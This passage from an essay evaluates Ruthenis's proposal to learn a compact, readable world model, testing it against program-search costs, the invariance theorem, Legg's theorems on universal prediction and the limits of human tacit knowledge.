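They found the winning tickets by training the full network first, so the method saved no computing overall. On larger image tasks, resetting the weights to their starting values no longer worked, so Frankle and colleagues had to return them to values from slightly later in training. These experiments fit Byrnes's idea that learning needs extra room, but they don't show that the discarded connections were storing hypotheses.

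### Searching for programs

A program can be much shorter than a neural network and easier to read, but it is usually harder to find. Gradient descent works out how to adjust every weight in a network at once. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 3.2e10 FLOP per token on top of making the prediction. Changing each weight separately and running the network again would take

8e9 × 1.6e10 ≈ 1.3e20 FLOP

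which is four billion times as much. Ordinary programs offer no such shortcut. Changing one character usually stops a program from working, and the failure seldom shows which character to change next. Finzi and colleagues call direct search over programs intractable, which is why they use neural networks to estimate epiplexity.

Program search has done better on small problems. In a 2020 contest on the first version of the ARC puzzles, the winning entry tried combinations of hand-written operations on coloured grids and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, when neural networks could solve almost none. But its author had chosen operations that suited the puzzles, which made the search much shorter.

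Language models can now supply these useful pieces. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models suggest changes to a program, and the system keeps the changes that score well. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, from 1969. The agent that wrote a Python copy of each ARC-AGI-3 game was also searching for programs.

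These results suggest that symbolic search isn't hopeless. They also depend on gradient descent, because a language model trained that way proposes programs that are likely to work, so the search can skip nearly all the others. A failed prediction then gives the agent a specific error to fix, much as learning one step of a staircase function helps a network learn the next. The $400 cost of running the ARC-AGI-3 agent on the games covers this search, but not the training of the language model that guided it.

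## Does cheap human thinking show that a compact world model is cheap to find?

Children learn how the world works within a few years, even though finding a short description of data can be hopeless in general. Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, takes the human case as evidence that a computer could build a compact world model efficiently. His argument in *Research Agenda* has four steps:

1. Human world models have layers, and people can read their own.
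2. People form these models at a reasonable computing cost, which may be very low.
3. So a process that outputs a compact, readable world model can be efficient.
4. Writing the model in a language that people choose, such as Python, adds only a fixed cost.

Ruthenis uses "layers" to mean that people understand a complicated thing through its parts. They think of a body as organs, organs as tissues and tissues as cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind once they understand the ones before it. He thinks this is a fact about the world as well as about people, as in Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. He also thinks the layered description is the shortest complete one, because it states only once what several parts have in common. A powerful enough compression program, given enough varied data, would therefore discover the layers. If the program measured description length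 in Python code, a programmer should be able to read the result.

### The purpose of the model and the unsolved problems

Ruthenis doubts that researchers will learn to make advanced AI safe in time. He instead wants a world model that has no goals of its own and holds enough knowledge to get people out of the danger. People might learn from it how to raise adult intelligence, copy minds into computers or explain what happens inside neural networks. He expects reading it to be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. In 2025 he thought the work might take three to five years.

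Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. Abstraction-learning means working out a higher-level thing from its parts, such as a cell from its molecules, and he considers its theory well developed. "Truesight" means recognising a familiar thing when its parts change. In the Game of Life, for example, a glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid, so it isn't made of a fixed set of cells. He has an idea of how to handle this but hasn't formalised it. Dataset-assembly means choosing which variables and moments to group together so that there is a stable pattern to learn. He writes in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* that the map for this problem is "pretty blank".

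These problems depend on one another. A program has to follow a glider across the grid to learn what it is, but it can't do that without knowing what to look for. Ruthenis says that looking for objects without a library of known ones is computationally intractable. So the difficulty that learning theory predicts arises in the part of his plan with the least theory.

He hoped AI mathematicians would do years of the work once he had stated the problems formally. That looks more realistic now that AI systems are helping solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but he doesn't expect to finish formally defining the model he wants until 2027.

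### How much of a world model its owner can read

Ruthenis points out that people can call up concepts such as cats and trees and reason with them. But a lot of knowledge isn't like this. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* lists architecture, medicine and science among the practices whose key principles people can't fully put into words. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who knows how a clarinet sounds but can't say it.

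The unreadable part may also be the most important. *limits to legibility* compares human reasoning to AlphaGo, the Go program. AlphaGo's search is easy to show because it is a series of board positions. Its evaluation of which positions are promising comes from a huge number of past games, and nobody can easily explain how a particular evaluation depends on them.

Ruthenis accepts that some of a person's model is open only to intuition, but he thinks the readable part is still enormous, since it includes all of science and technology. One reader answered that science is a joint effort, so it can only accumulate steps that people can explain to each other. The steps inside one scientist's head are often much harder to explain, and the reader's example was research taste, the sense of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. This example is awkward for Ruthenis because *Part 3* identifies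 research taste as the human version of dataset-assembly, which he has no theory for and which people can do without being able to say how.

The evidence for layers is better. Kryven and Curtis (2025), in *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, studied how people find their way around spaces with a regular structure. People planned in reusable pieces, as if their mental map were a short program that generates the layout rather than a drawing of it. A computer model that used such programs predicted people's behaviour better than planners without them, and needed far less memory. But someone can plan this way without being able to write the program down. The computer model also started with people's prior knowledge of the world, so its efficiency doesn't account for the resources needed to acquire that knowledge.

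### A useful model or the shortest one

Ruthenis has in mind a lossless description, from which a computer could reconstruct all the original data. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish lossless descriptions from lossy ones, and from descriptions that keep the meaningful part of the data and treat the rest as noise. Human memory is extremely lossy, since people keep only a tiny fraction of what their eyes send to the brain. Someone who comes back from a walk can describe the route but not the position of every leaf.

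The human case therefore shows only that a useful, lossy model is feasible to learn. Ruthenis could adopt this easier target, but he expects a readable result because a compressor that gets close to the shortest description has to encode each shared fact only once. Nobody knows how close people come to the shortest description.

The shortest description might also be unreadable. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, points out that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, since any remaining pattern would allow more compression. Programmers see a milder version of this in "code golf", a game of writing the shortest possible program, which usually makes the code hard to follow. Ruthenis expects some code golf in his model and thinks practical adjustments can reduce it. Those adjustments would have to make the description longer, though, and someone would have to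 decide which repetitions and explanations help a reader.

A reader of *Part 3* suggested skipping the world model and spending one to six months on the target problem. For example, someone trying to improve human intelligence through genetics could learn the subject more easily from a textbook, which is written to teach and not just to be short. Ruthenis replied that general methods often beat methods designed for one field, as language models have done. But language models did this without being readable, so their success supports general learning methods more than it supports the readable world model he wants.

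### Which computing cost the argument needs

Ruthenis says that people form world models with a reasonable amount of computing, by which he means the computing needed to learn them. He adds that this amount may be "shockingly low", citing a post whose numbers feel somewhat low to him but which he thinks points in the right direction. His claim fits the lifetime estimate of about 1e24 FLOP, but not the 1e41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for evolution. Nor is it enough for the argument that a model takes little computing to run, because a system that runs on one gaming card may have taken any amount of computing to find.

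The right comparison depends on what the process starts with. Ruthenis would give it a large and varied body of data, such as the Pile, a collection of text for training language models. Like a child, it would then get the results of human culture without having to produce them. But a child also inherits a way of learning, while Ruthenis has to work one out. If he finds one as good as the brain's, the lifetime estimate is a reasonable guide to the computing it would need. Until then, the small amount of computing a child uses is only weak evidence of how much the search for a world model would take.

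Ruthenis recognised the risk in a progress update for donors, where he wrote that a version of his algorithm fast enough to run might require an insight as large as deep learning. He compared this to trying to invent AI without knowing calculus, when nothing about the goal would suggest gradient descent. He thinks existing tools will probably be enough, and he put the chance of having the theory he needs at 50% within 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028.

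Byrnes raised another difference in the comments on *Research Agenda*. Someone could study the wrinkles in shirts forever, so a learner has to want something to know what is worth studying. He thinks a good world model therefore needs an agent. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data, and that whoever uses the model could supply the purpose. That might work for a narrow subject, but people would then be doing some of the searching, and a count of FLOP would not include their work. The omission could be large, because choosing what to observe can make learning far easier, as it does for someone who can flip the lamp's switches one at a time.

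### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Ruthenis bases his claim about translation on the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Here K_A(*x*) is the length of the shortest program in A that prints *x*, and K_B(*x*) is the same for B. The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other. Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program in B gives a program that works in A. The interpreter adds the same length whatever the program does. A one-megabyte interpreter would make a 4-gigabyte world model only 0.025% longer.

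The constant can also be very large. According to *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), anyone can give a string almost any complexity by designing a language for it. For instance, in a language where the letter W stands for one world model, that model is one letter long. But translating it into Python requires an interpreter that contains the whole model, so the Python version is no shorter than before.

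Ruthenis concludes that the computing needed for a translation would be fixed too. This is true if translating just means adding an interpreter, which takes no search but leaves the original program as hard to read as before. For example, a short Python program can run Qwen3-8B, so that network already has a description in Python, but nobody can read a world model in the program and its 16 gigabytes of numbers.

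He answers that each of those numbers adds to the description's length, so if the world has the simple layers he expects, a much shorter description exists, and a good compressor would use it. But the compressor has to find that description first, and the invariance theorem puts no limit on how long that takes.

Encryption makes the gap clear. Suppose that language B is Python with Alice's secret 256-bit key built in, and that a file contains a million zeros encrypted with that key. In B, a short program prints the file: "encrypt a million zeros". In ordinary Python the program also has to state the key, which adds 32 bytes and a little code. So the two lengths are nearly equal, as the theorem requires. But someone who has only the file and ordinary Python would have to find the key among

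2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2e77 possibilities

Even 1e41 operations, Cotra's estimate for evolution, would test at most about one in every 1e36 keys. Compact models of ordinary data are probably much easier to find. The example shows only that a small difference in length doesn't mean that little searching is needed.

Ruthenis also considers what would happen if the best language for describing the world were very strange. The compressor would have to define that language in Python, and he expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that a person could follow. Each step might be short, but short rules can have consequences that are very hard to follow. For example, the cellular automaton Rule 30 fits on one line and produces patterns that look chaotic.

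### Legg's theorem

Another reader doubted that a world model could be both powerful and easy to read, and cited a theorem from Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a certain Kolmogorov complexity must be about that complex itself. A program learns a sequence if, from some point on, it always predicts the next symbol correctly.

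The proof uses a program that runs a predictor and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor has 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100 bits, the program has 10,100 bits and generates a sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. So any predictor that can learn all sequences with programs of up to 10,100 bits must be longer than 10,000 bits, even with unlimited data and computing time. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) similarly concludes that no learning algorithm anyone could implement can learn all computable data.

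Ruthenis replied that something complex can still be organised. Wikipedia is far too big to hold in mind, but people can use it because they look up only what they need. He thinks the world can be divided into modules in the same way.

He is right about the theorem, which concerns length and not organisation. But good organisation would be essential, because reading 4 gigabytes at 45 bits a second, the highest rate that Zheng and Meister list for reading, would take more than 22 years without a break. The theorem gives no reason to expect a learner to produce something well organised. Wyeth notes that a language model's training algorithm is fairly simple but the trained model is highly complicated. In the discussion of his essay, one reader asked where an AI would keep the fact that tires are usually black. If programmers wrote such facts into the source code, it would become extremely complicated.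 Otherwise the AI has to learn them, and the complexity ends up in what it has learned.

Legg also showed that the sequences which force a predictor to be long are extraordinarily expensive to generate. If some program takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach the *n*th symbol, for all large enough *n*, then one short, fixed predictor can learn the sequence. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, and copies the first one that fits. After 100 symbols this takes up to

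2¹⁰¹ × 2¹⁰¹ ≈ 6e60 steps

If the world follows laws that are reasonably quick to compute, a short predictor for it exists, but nobody could run it. A practical predictor has to be longer, and people or machines have to find the extra content.

Legg also proved that, past a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to that complexity. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to derive such an algorithm from theory, but Ruthenis needs a predictor only for this world, and neither theorem rules one out.

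### Would it take a revolution in program induction?

Program induction is the study of how to make computers infer programs from examples. A researcher in the field who co-authored the navigation study told Ruthenis that his plan seemed to need a major revolution in program induction, or even a complete solution to its central problem.

Ruthenis replied that almost any project sounds impossible if you describe it in terms of the wrong field. Before cars, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour might have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. Some geometry problems require a complicated system of equations if you use coordinates, but only a few lines with the right theorem. He plans to use information theory, natural abstractions and deep learning to produce a program without searching through programs directly. He called this kind of approach high-risk.

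The researcher wasn't persuaded, because the field already uses neural networks and cognitive scientists have proposed layered, program-like representations for decades. The researcher asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced a practical algorithm, and what Ruthenis could do that Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense by hand, could not. Ruthenis called this the sort of criticism he was looking for but answered privately, because he thought it unwise to publish what gives him an edge. He also believes that sharing details of a powerful compression algorithm would be dangerous.

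The car example shows that an easier route sometimes exists, but the example is well known because someone found the route. Inventors still had to build an engine before they could make a car. The equivalent in Ruthenis's plan is a fast way to choose what to group together and learn from, which he doesn't yet have. His reasons for optimism may be good, but other people can't check them.

### What survives, and how to test it

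A narrower argument is stronger. People show that a learner with a good inherited method, some choice over its data and access to other people's knowledge can form a layered, lossy model with roughly 1e22 to 1e25 FLOP. So the regularities that people rely on can't be as hard to find as an encryption key, at least for a learner that starts with the right method. If a learner that knows one layer of the world can detect traces of the next, as in a staircase function, other efficient learners may exist too. A separate process might then write out the parts of the model that fit in a program.

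There is some small-scale evidence of this. The agent that wrote Python copies of the ARC-AGI-3 games produced world models that people can read. But those games have fixed rules, and the agent relied on a pretrained language model.

More convincing evidence would come from a subject without fixed rules, such as the chemistry of a living cell. A program would have to choose its own variables from raw measurements and write a model that is much shorter than a neural network but predicts about as well. Biologists should then be able to read the model and answer questions about conditions missing from the data. The total computing would have to include training any language model that helped. Repeating the test on larger subjects would show whether the computing needed grows in proportion to the size of the model or multiplies with every layer.

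The translation claim can be tested more directly. Ruthenis says that language models already learn roughly the right structure, and that building a translator from this structure into ordinary code would take a nearly fixed amount of computing. Researchers could try to turn a series of increasingly large trained networks into readable programs that predict as well as the networks do. If he is right, building the translator should take about as much computing for the largest network as for the smallest.
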